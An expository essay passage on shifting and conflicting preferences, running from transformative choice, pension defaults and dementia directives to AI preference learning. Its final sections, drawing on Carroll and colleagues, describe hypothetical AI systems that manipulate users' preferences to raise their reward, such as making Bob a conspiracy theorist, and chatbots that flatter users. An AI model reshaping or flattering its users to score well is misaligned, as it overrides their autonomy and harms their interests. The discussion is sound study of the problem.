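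Pettigrew offers these as considerations. He finds few constraints on the weights, and thinks those few are closer to moral than rational requirements. Two people in Aneri's position could therefore choose weights of 0.6 and 0.8, take different jobs, and both be rational. The formula makes their disagreement over the weights precise, but it doesn't settle which job either of them should take.

### Working towards a value

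The selves discussed so far each had a finished set of values, but Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often change their values through a long effort to grasp something they only partly appreciate. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. If she already loved it, she would hardly need the class, and if she only wanted a good grade, she would not be trying to acquire a new value. She senses that the music has a value she cannot yet fully appreciate, and she may have to promise herself a reward for staying awake through a symphony.

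Callard calls this aspiration. The student's reason for listening is provisional, because she expects to understand it properly only when she has become the person she is trying to be. On this account, she treats her future self's understanding as the standard and her present understanding as incomplete, so she does not need to calculate how much her future self will enjoy Brahms or bargain with that self over how much each one's values should count.

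Giang, one of Pettigrew's own characters, fits this account. He values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, so he considers spending more time with her. A prospective parent could likewise see something in her friends' lives with their children that she cannot fully appreciate yet. This partial understanding can give her a reason to move towards parenthood, even if Paul is right that she does not know what it is like.

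Aspiration does not explain every change of values. Pyotr, for example, did not aspire to become bourgeois. A recruit to a cult may also work hard towards values she cannot yet grasp, and believe that her doubts only show how far she has to go. The effort feels much the same whether or not the values are worth acquiring, so she also needs advice from people outside the cult.

### Decisions too big for the usual method

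Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised the problem of transformative choices decades before Paul's work. *Opting* compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She calls a decision "opting" when it will change the core of a person's beliefs and desires, it cannot be reversed, and the person knows both. The rejected option also stays with the person, who may judge the rest of their life against it.

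A person who opts can gather evidence and weigh her reasons as carefully as possible. But she has to weigh them by her present beliefs and desires, and the choice will replace the basis on which she judges what is rational. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual idea of rational choice, as finding the best option, does not fully apply. She does not think people who opt are irrational, since they can hardly violate a standard that doesn't settle their choice.

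She also suspects that people find such decisions so hard to face that they disguise them. Some drift, taking one small step after another until they have settled into a marriage or a career without ever deciding on it. Others come to see one option as inevitable, which makes the decision feel more like a religious conversion.

Dividing a big decision into small ones can be sensible when a person does it deliberately. A couple might live together before they marry, and an academic might teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. Aneri could ask to spend some time with the police before signing up. Each step gives the person information and leaves her a way back. It may also change her values a little, so she has to keep checking that she is not drifting.

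However, a person cannot try parenthood for a month before deciding. Ullmann-Margalit acknowledges that some decisions cannot be divided like this, and leaves open whether there is a reasonable way to make them.

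## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should institutions act on?

Employers, courts and hospitals often have to act for someone else, and what that person wants may depend on when and how the institution asks.

Suppose Ben starts a job at a company with a pension plan. If he has to fill in a form to join, he never gets round to it and saves nothing. If the company enrols him automatically and lets him opt out, he stays in and saves 3% of his pay. Many real workers behave like this. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) cites a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which automatic enrolment raised initial membership of a company's plan from 49% to 86%.

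The company can't avoid influencing Ben, because it needs some rule for employees who do nothing. It could pick the rule based on the choices he makes consistently, what he would want if he made no mistakes, how many options each rule gives him, or a standard that doesn't depend on what he wants.

### Choices that never conflict

The most cautious proposal comes from the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the setting that may affect a choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. The order of a menu is one example, and a default is another. They then define "better" like this:

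x P* y if and only if, for every setting (X, d) in G where x and y are both in X, y is not in C(X, d)

X is the set of options, d is the ancillary condition, and C(X, d) contains the options the person is willing to choose in that setting. G is the collection of settings the planner takes guidance from. x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose Ben's plan offers two funds that differ only in their fees. He can choose the cheaper fund, the more expensive fund or no saving, and the company knows what he would do in three settings.

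| Setting | If Ben does nothing | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up form | He saves nothing | No saving |
| Automatic enrolment | He joins the cheap fund | Cheap fund |
| Compulsory form | He cannot start work | Cheap fund |

- **Cheap fund or expensive fund:** Ben never takes the expensive fund when the cheap one is available, so the cheap fund is better.
- **No saving or expensive fund:** He never takes the expensive fund here either, so not saving is better.
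- **Cheap fund or no saving:** He chooses each of them at least once when the other is available, so neither is better.

The company learns that it should keep Ben out of the expensive fund, but not whether to enrol him. Even the first conclusion would fail if the company also considered enrolling people in the expensive fund and Ben would stay there out of inertia. He would then choose each of the three options in some setting, so P* would rank none of them above another.

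We can estimate how often this happens from the figures in Madrian and Shea's study. Suppose the employees under the two rules were alike, and nobody would sign up if he had to but opt out if he were enrolled automatically. Then 49% would save under either rule, 14% would not save under either, and 37% would go along with the default. P* ranks saving above not saving for the first group and below it for the second, but gives no ranking for the 37%, who are the only people whose initial saving depends on which default the company chooses.

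Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity so that they never overrule a choice. They prove that P* never ranks options in a cycle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A, and that any other relation that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options.

They also allow planners to delete a choice from G if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking the wrong way, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a bus. If a quiz shows that Ben didn't know his employer would add to his contributions, the company could delete his failure to sign up and would then judge saving to be better for him.

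Bernheim and Rangel argue that if Ben is asked which of his choices should count, his answer is just one more choice. Suppose he plans today to start saving next month, but spends the money when next month comes. If the company asks him today whether to respect the plan or the spending, he is as far from temptation as he was when he made the plan, so his answer can't show that people judge better from a distance.

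### What people would want without error

Thaler and Sunstein are more willing to overrule choices. They think people sometimes choose badly by their own standards, and would choose differently with full information, unlimited reasoning ability and no lack of willpower. On their view, the company should enrol Ben if he would want to join after thinking about it.

One of their examples suggests that people's choices can differ from their considered judgements. Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler asked employees to bring in their pension statements and showed them the retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, and two that matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

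Philosophers have used a similar idea to explain what is good for a person. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want him to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, even though he wouldn't need them himself. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" views.

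Both versions assume that a person still has a definite preference once errors are removed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They think behavioural economists picture each person as a rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, but have no evidence that such a chooser exists.

In a thought experiment, Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. He knows how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle how much pleasure is worth giving up for better health. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of good reasoning if he takes it. In that case, removing Joe's errors would not reveal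 which dessert he really prefers.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Some pension decisions are also plain mistakes. In 2011 James Choi, David Laibson and Madrian studied American employees over 59½ who could contribute to their pension, collect their employer's matching payment and withdraw the money without penalty. More than a third did not contribute enough to collect the full match, losing an average of 1.6% of their pay each year.

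Ben is younger and can't take the money straight back out. To decide whether to save 3% or 10%, he has to weigh comfort at 30 against comfort at 75, and he may never have decided how much each matters to him. The company can reasonably treat the expensive fund as a mistake, but it has less reason to think that Ben secretly prefers one savings rate.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming that anyone has an inner rational chooser. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reached them. This answers the objection that purification rests on bad psychology. However, several savings rates might fit equally well with everything else Ben thinks and wants.

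Railton's adviser also has difficulty comparing whole lives. David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed person could not appreciate some lives. Part of what it is like to be Amish may be not knowing what other lives are like, so an adviser who had experienced them all could not experience that one properly. He might learn about each life in turn and forget the others in between, but he would have to remember them all at once to compare them. In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), Sobel adds that our limitations help shape how we are able to value things at all.

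Rosati objects that the adviser may have no authority over the person he advises. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Ben could fairly reply that his ambitions are still his, even if someone who had lived a thousand lives might find them narrow.

These objections matter less for a pension, because Ben's adviser only needs to understand compound interest and know how it feels to be old and short of money, not what every possible life is like. Even so, a better informed Ben might want to save more without having a precise amount in mind.

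### More options, whatever people want

Robert Sugden, one of SuperReasoner's inventors, goes further. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he suggests that the best explanations of human decisions may not involve coherent preferences at all. If so, economists who try to satisfy such preferences are trying to satisfy something that doesn't exist.

In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) proposes that institutions should expand what people can choose. If list B contains everything on list A plus something more, B gives Ben more opportunity, whichever item he ends up wanting. His wants need not be consistent, but he has to take responsibility for his choices, including those he regrets.

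Traders could exploit people with inconsistent preferences, as in Ruth's money pump. Sugden responds with a model in which rational traders compete to profit from irrational consumers, and the resulting market still satisfies the opportunity criterion. If one trader charges Ruth ten cents to swap dishes, another can offer the same swap for less.

On this criterion, the company should offer Ben a pension plan and let him leave it, because compulsory saving gives him less opportunity than a plan he can refuse. But if leaving is easy, the sign-up form and automatic enrolment give him the same options, so the criterion does not rank them. It also cannot rank two lists of options when each contains something the other lacks. For example, if the company can afford to add to employees' pensions or to offer them cheap loans, but not both, neither of Ben's possible lists is longer in Sugden's sense.

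More options can also make people less likely to choose anything. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who would take strawberry jam over any other single flavour but buys nothing when the shop offers thirty. Sugden could answer that the strawberry jam was available and the shopper was free to walk away. This answer works less well for the bank customers in the Philippines who asked for accounts that would block their own withdrawals. They wanted fewer options later because they knew they would otherwise withdraw the money. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it still takes too little account of psychology.

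### Standards that do not depend on preference

The three approaches so far all take people's wants or choices seriously, whatever produced them. Jon Elster questioned this in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. If he no longer wants them, he loses nothing by going without, so a planner who only tries to satisfy preferences has no reason to give him any.

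Elster distinguished this kind of adaptive preference from a deliberate change of desires. A dancer who injures her knee, for example, may work at learning to love choreography instead. The fox stopped wanting the grapes without noticing the change, and would probably want them again if he could reach them.

Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. A survey of their satisfaction before the programme would have given the government little reason to improve their water supply.

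Nussbaum therefore argues that governments should secure a list of central capabilities for everyone, including bodily health, education and control over one's surroundings. A capability is something a person is really able to do, so people remain free not to use it, as when someone with enough to eat chooses to fast.

On this view, the government should make sure Ben can live decently in old age, even if he says now that he doesn't mind being poor. A basic state pension would do this without forcing him to prefer anything. But Nussbaum's list does not determine how much he should save beyond that.

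Comfortable people may dismiss any choice by a poor person that they would not make themselves. Serene Khader warned against this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may believe that she deserves less. Or she may think the arrangement unjust but accept it because she has worked out that the family depends on his wages. An aid worker who wrongly assumes that she thinks she deserves less may take away an arrangement that protects her without offering anything better.

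Khader still thinks that some preferences call for outside help. These are preferences that are bad for a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in bad conditions, and that she would probably give up in better ones. Even when a preference seems to fit this description, the aid worker should treat that judgment as a suspicion to discuss with the person, who usually knows more about her own options. Similarly, if Ben earns little and does not save, his employer should find out whether he has expensive debts before concluding that he has given up on old age.

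### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off periods deal with conflicts between a person's choices on different days. In the European Union, people who buy something online usually have 14 days to change their minds. American law gives people three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers. These rules assume that a buyer judges better once the salesman has gone.

This is a modest kind of purification, because the law removes pressure without deciding what the buyer ought to want. But waiting introduces new influences. In an experiment described by Infante and colleagues, students who had just received a coffee mug typically asked $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. A buyer may therefore value a new coat more once it is in her wardrobe than she did in the shop. Returning the coat also takes more effort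 than keeping it.

In 2014 the law professor Jeff Sovern published a survey in which most American sellers said that buyers rarely or never used their right to cancel. The survey doesn't show how many buyers were happy with their purchase and how many never got round to cancelling. A rule under which the sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it a few days later would undo more hasty purchases, but it would also cancel sales that people wanted but forgot to confirm. Either rule leaves some forgetful people with a result they did not want, so lawmakers should probably require confirmation only for large purchases that are hard to reverse.

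### Defaults

Employers who accept that they must set a default still have to decide which one. Thaler and Sunstein suggest three ways to choose when employers can't directly measure what is good for people.

An employer can set the default for its retirement plan to whatever most employees would choose if they had to choose explicitly. This works if the majority would choose the same option regardless of the starting point, but otherwise the reasoning is circular. The employer can also require everyone to choose. In research by Choi and colleagues, more employees joined under this approach than when they had to fill in a form to sign up, but fewer than under automatic enrolment. Some people, however, would rather not have to choose.

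The last substitute is to pick the default that the fewest people reject. In the pension study, 49% of employees joined when the default was not to save, while 14% were outside the plan when the default was to save. If both defaults were equally hard to change, this suggests that saving was more popular.

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck developed this kind of reasoning in 2020. On the earlier assumptions, 63% of employees would make the same choice under either default, and 78% of that group (49 of the 63) would save. If the other 37% had similar preferences, about 78% of them would want to save too. But their preferences may differ, because people who ignore pension forms may be poorer, busier or less interested in the future than people who fill them in. The calculation also assumes that people like Ben have a preference that the default hides, which Infante and colleagues would dispute.

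A default can also lead some people to save less. The company Madrian and Shea studied enrolled people at 3% of their pay, and some employees who would otherwise have saved more stayed at that rate. Thaler and Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow programme invites people to agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to use it, those who joined increased their saving from 3.5% of their pay to 11.6% in a little over two years. They had volunteered, so the result does not show what would happen to everyone else.

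The benefits of automatic enrolment may also be smaller than early studies suggested. In 2024 Choi, Laibson and colleagues estimated that in the long run it raises saving by only 0.6% of income, partly because people often withdraw their savings when they change jobs. Another 2024 study, of small British employers, found that each month of automatic enrolment added between £32 and £38 to the average employee's pension savings but also £7 to unsecured debts such as overdrafts. Thaler and Sunstein acknowledge that people who are very short of cash may be worse off in a plan. The company should probably enrol Ben automatically, make it easy for him to opt out, and clearly remind him that he can.

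### Surveys that put a price on public goods

Governments sometimes need to know how much people value something that nobody sells. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers working for the state asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median was about $31 per household, or $2.8 billion for the whole country.

Economists funded by Exxon tried to show that people's answers to surveys about what they would pay to protect nature mean little. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They may have been expressing concern about birds in general, without having a value in mind for each one. Defenders of these surveys reply that in many better-designed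 ones, people say they would pay more to protect more.

In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could provide a starting point for courts. The panel recommended asking people whether they would vote for a programme that would cost them a stated amount, and reminding them of what else they could do with the money.

The panel also recommended asking what people would pay to protect something rather than what they would accept to give it up. People usually name a much higher figure for the second, as they did with the mugs. The panel preferred the lower figure because it is more cautious, but this choice is not neutral. A survey can't settle whether the public already has a right to a clean coast, but if it does, it seems fairer to ask what people would accept for losing it.

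A government can still use these figures when they all support the same decision. For example, if double hulls for tankers would cost less than the lowest estimate of what people would pay for them, the government doesn't need to decide which estimate is right. But when the decision depends on which question people were asked, officials who pick one question and present the result as the public's preference are making the decision themselves.

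### Deliberative assemblies

Another response to unstable opinions is to help people think about an issue before asking their opinion. The political scientist James Fishkin invites a random sample of the public to spend a weekend reading balanced material, questioning experts and talking in small groups with a moderator. In polls he helped run for electricity companies in Texas in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% before the discussions to 84% afterward.

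Deliberation may also make a group's preferences easier to combine. If a third of voters prefer A to B to C, a third prefer B to C to A, and the rest prefer C to A to B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This can't happen if all voters place the options on the same scale, such as low to high spending, and each prefers options closer to her favourite point. Christian List, Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2013 that deliberation tended to bring people closer to sharing such a scale, especially on issues that had received little public attention.

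But discussion does not always improve judgement. In 2005 Sunstein and colleagues brought together small groups of liberals in one Colorado city and small groups of conservatives in another. After they talked about climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, most groups' views became more extreme. Fishkin's methods are meant to prevent this by mixing people with different opinions, but the organisers still choose the experts and write the briefing. Their influence on the result is less obvious and harder to measure than that of a default option.

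Assemblies create another conflict, between the few people who have deliberated and the many who have not. In Ireland, 64% of a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that abortion be available without restriction as to reason, and the next year 66% of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban. In Ontario, an assembly of 103 citizens strongly recommended a new electoral system in 2007, but 63% of voters voted to keep the old one. Ontario's assembly had spent months on the question, so its reasons deserved attention. But voters had not chosen its members to decide for them, and the referendum let them consider its advice and reject it.

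### Margo's earlier wishes

An advance medical directive tells doctors how to treat a patient who can no longer decide for herself. It works well enough for someone who is permanently unconscious, since she has no present wishes that could conflict with it. Dementia is harder, because a patient may seem to enjoy a life she once said she would not want.

The best-known case comes from Andrew Firlik, who as a medical student regularly visited Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same simple picture every day, leafed through mystery novels without following the plot and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while well, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed after getting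 dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin argued that doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. A woman who prized her independence might think years of dementia would spoil the life she had built, however pleasant they felt. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her last competent view still stands. Dworkin thought the right to make such decisions exists to let people shape their lives by their own values, and that ignoring the directive would take this away from her.

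Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives the earlier Margo too much power over a woman who has good reason to go on living. Many people take life as it comes and don't care about its shape as a whole. Healthy people also often know little about dementia and may imagine only misery. A competent patient who signs a directive against surgery can learn more and change her mind when the time comes, but Margo can't. Dresser also raised the possibility, suggested by Parfit's work, that so little connects the two Margos that the directive's author is deciding whether somebody else lives. She concluded that doctors should protect a conscious patient's present interests.

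Bernheim and Rangel's approach does not clearly favour either side. They treat the choices of people with severe dementia as suspect, and suggest estimating what a patient would choose from the choices of similar people who can still process information. Margo could still process information when she made her directive, which counts in its favour. But someone with a sound mind who enjoyed her days as much as Margo does would presumably take the antibiotics.

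In 1999 Agnieszka Jaworska questioned a premise that Dworkin and Dresser largely share, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, and not merely enjoy them, long after they have lost the ability to see their lives as a whole. A patient may be proud of helping with research, or think it important to comfort her neighbour. If a patient can still value things, her doctors are dealing with a change in her values as well as her mood, and her present values deserve respect even if she needs help to act on them. It is unclear whether Margo could still value things in this way.

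Dresser's point about information seems the strongest, and more detailed directives could partly address it. If Margo wrote only that she never wanted to live with dementia, she may not have considered that she might be happy with it. If she had spent time with people who had the disease, and then wrote that she would refuse treatment even if she were happy, lack of information is a much weaker reason to override her directive. Someone who still thinks doctors should give her the antibiotics has to say that a competent person's values do not entitle her to make this decision for her later self.

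In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, whose written request for euthanasia left it unclear whether she expected to confirm it when the time came. She had sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and her family held her when she moved during the procedure. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the doctor's acquittal and ruled that a written request can be valid even if the patient can no longer express her wishes. Unlike Margo, the woman was often distressed, so the doctor did not have to weigh her request against a contented life.

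Patients also differ in how strictly they want doctors to follow their directives. In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients to imagine that they had advanced Alzheimer's, and 39% would give their doctor and family no freedom to override their instructions, while 31% would give them complete freedom. Directive forms could include this question. The answer would still come from the earlier self, so it would not satisfy Dresser when a patient had allowed no exceptions. But if a patient had given complete freedom, a doctor could treat her when she was happy without going against anything she had asked for.

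## How should an AI system represent values that shift?

Margo's doctor could visit her, talk to her family and read what she had written. Developers who want an AI system to act on people's values have to decide in advance how it should handle conflicts like hers for millions of users they will never meet, and they usually have to express the answer in numbers.

### Learning from comparisons

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which developers use to specify what an AI system should pursue. Nobody knows how to write such a rule by hand for something as vague as a helpful answer, so developers show people two answers at a time, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to their choices. They then train the system to give answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

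The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. An equivalent version is easier to work with:

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = r(A) − r(B)

If two options have the same reward, people should choose each half the time. If people choose A 80% of the time, the gap between the rewards is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Fitting a reward function means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

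In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues used a version in which a patient's score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the person deciding gives a weight of 0.10 to each year of life gained and 0.15 to each year already spent waiting. A patient who would gain 12 years and has waited 8 years scores 2.4, while one who would gain 13 years and has just joined the list scores 1.3. The gap is 1.1, so the formula predicts that the person deciding will choose the first patient about 75% of the time.

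The formula treats inconsistent answers as a sign that two options are close in value. It therefore gives the same small gap in value for someone who agonises over which of two patients should get a kidney, and answers differently each time, as for someone who doesn't care who gets it.

A model of a person's values also goes wrong when the person's choices depend on the setting. Suppose Ruth chooses risotto over lamb at 80% of the dinners she eats alone, but lamb over risotto at 80% of those she eats with her grandmother. If the data contain equal numbers of each kind of dinner and don't record who was there, a model will learn that she is equally likely to choose either dish.

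| Data | Share choosing risotto | Learned reward gap, risotto minus lamb |
|---|---|---|
| Dinners alone | 80% | 1.39 |
| Dinners with grandmother | 20% | −1.39 |
| All dinners together | 50% | 0 |

The model represents Ruth as indifferent, which she isn't in either setting. If she had eaten alone at three-quarters of the recorded dinners, the pooled share would be 65% and the gap 0.62, so the model would represent her as mildly preferring the risotto. Her apparent preference would depend on which dinners the developer happened to record.

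Recording who she is with would solve this problem, but developers cannot record everything that affects a choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls the missing information hidden context and analyzes what a model learns without it. The model ranks options roughly by how often each would beat the others across all contexts, a rule known as the Borda count, so it gives too little weight to strong preferences.

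In one of the paper's examples, students ask a model about college, and a few of them have low incomes and badly need to hear about a grant. Suppose 90 students in 100 find a paragraph about the grant slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other ten gain 50 points each from reading it. Including the paragraph produces a total gain of 500 points and a total loss of 90. But 90% of the comparisons will favour leaving it out, so the model learns to leave it out. The paper proposes learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that a developer who sees a wide range knows the answer's value depends on something the data doesn't record.

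### Telling what people want from how they err

A developer could record every detail of Ruth's dinners and still not know whether she wanted the lamb. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine that function.

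They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the planner p turns her wants into actions, including any mistakes she makes on the way. Her policy, π, is the full list of what she would do in every situation, so:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so nothing that Ruth does can rule out any account of what she wants. Her order of lamb, for example, has at least these three explanations:

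- **She wants the lamb** and is good at getting what she wants.
- **She wants to avoid the lamb** and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
- **She wants nothing at all** and orders lamb as automatically as a knee jerks.

All three fit her behaviour perfectly, and so does the more plausible explanation that she thinks the risotto is better but gives in to the smell. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

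Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and find that preferring simpler explanations does not help either. An observer who already has a description of Ruth's behaviour needs only a few more lines of code to add that she wants to do exactly what she does, or that she wants nothing. A sensible account has to include how strongly smells, hurry and company each affect her, which takes much more code. Reversing both her wants and her planner adds almost nothing to the program, so even a sensible account has an alternative of about the same length in which she wants the opposite.

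The claim that any sensible account must be long is a conjecture, based on the number and variety of human biases and on centuries of failure to find a simple theory of them. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is short.

People still work out what their friends want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and think AI systems will need them too.

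Even weak assumptions can rule out many explanations of a person's choices. If a developer assumes that people usually get what they want when a decision is easy, the system can reject the explanation that Ruth always does the opposite of what she wants. If the developer also assumes that people tend to regret their mistakes, and Ruth regretted choosing the lamb, the system has some reason to think she preferred the risotto.

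The assumption that most systems use is noisy rationality. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, it makes the chance of choosing an option c proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c)

Here β measures how reliably people pick the better option, not present bias. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as it rises they come closer to always choosing the best option. With this assumption, a system can recover a person's ranking of the options from choices that contain random mistakes. But if temptation leads Ruth to order the lamb at nine out of ten dinners, the system will conclude that she prefers it.

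Other researchers have built systems that estimate a specific bias, such as present bias, together with the person's preferences. Such a system can treat a broken plan to save as a lapse. However, it may also mistake a change of mind for a lapse, and it will misread any bias its designers left out.

Asking Ruth still requires assumptions, because her answer, like Ben's about his pension, is one more piece of behaviour. The designers have to decide how much weight to give her words relative to her orders, and they can't determine that from the data. It is a reasonable judgement to make, and people make it about their friends all the time.

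### When the system can change the person

An AI system that talks to people every day can change what they want as well as observe it, which makes the choice between their earlier and later preferences more dangerous. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger.

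Alice's assistant is in the same position as Anna, whose husband asked her to hold him to his youthful socialism, but the assistant's training adds a complication. If its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice may end up entirely content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

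Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematical model of an AI system's decisions to cover such cases. Their model has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of states of the person's mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions the system can take, a
- a rule giving the chance of each next pair of states, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)
- a reward function for each state of mind, R_θ(s, a, s′)

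The standard model has one reward function, which never changes. In a model where a person's values can shift, the system's action affects her next state of mind as well as the world, and her state of mind determines how she evaluates what happens. If no course of action is best by all the reward functions she could come to have, the designer has to choose which of those functions count.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now hates conspiracy theories and scores each showing at −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further showing at 100. Suppose that leaving him alone always scores 0, and that the system aims for the highest total, with Bob scoring each round as he feels at the time. Over H rounds, showing him conspiracy theories every time scores

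−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would lose the system 100 over one round and break even over two. Over ten rounds it would gain the system 800, so that is the best plan. The original Bob would have scored the same ten rounds at −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table's last column applies each to ten rounds with Bob.

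| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness | Does the system change Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy | Yes |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores every earlier objection | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person as she is at the start | Locks in her first preferences, and may still change her | No |
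| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Rules out improving on that path, and may still change her | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how she develops | Often leaves the system little to do | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and hides delayed harm | No |
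| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to pick the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Often permits only inaction | No |

Six of the eight can leave Bob alone, but most of those six go wrong in other examples from Carroll and colleagues. One, adapted from Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. A system that uses his initial preferences will push him to become one, and will keep encouraging him after he becomes a poet and hates it. Following his natural path doesn't help, because without the system he would have kept his ambition and never acted on it.

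A system that looks only one step ahead cannot plan to change anybody, which seems safer, but it also ignores later harm. It will always choose a headline that promises too much, because the headline raises a reader's interest today and damages her trust only tomorrow. A system that looks further ahead can take that damage into account, but slower kinds of influence also become worthwhile to it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences, a system that adds up real-time rewards over a long enough period will always make the change if the person's average score would be higher afterwards, because any one-off loss eventually becomes small by comparison.

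They also argue that developers already use some of these objectives unintentionally. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. This may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. The comparisons are approximate, and the same training can resemble more than one objective.

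Under ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, a system may act only if every version of the person that could come about would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Among the plans that meet this condition, it must choose one for which no other plan would be better for one version without being worse for another. This is close to Bernheim and Rangel's rule for the pension plan and has a similar drawback, because the system must do nothing whenever versions of a person disagree about every alternative. It also gives a veto to versions of the person that nobody would want to consult. If Miss Watson could have come to reject slavery, the version of her who still believed in it could have blocked any help towards that change.

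The mathematics cannot show which changes are improvements. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that looks welcome. Suppose the system plays symphonies to someone who hates them at first and later loves them. The scores are the same as Bob's, but many people would be grateful for the change. Whoever chooses the objective therefore decides which changes are legitimate, even if she thinks the choice is technical.

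Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a neat solution, but they are not pessimistic. People help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of which wishes count.

### Whether AI assistants change minds

Recent experiments show that conversations with AI systems can change people's opinions, but the change usually fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, people retained 36% to 42% of the immediate change.

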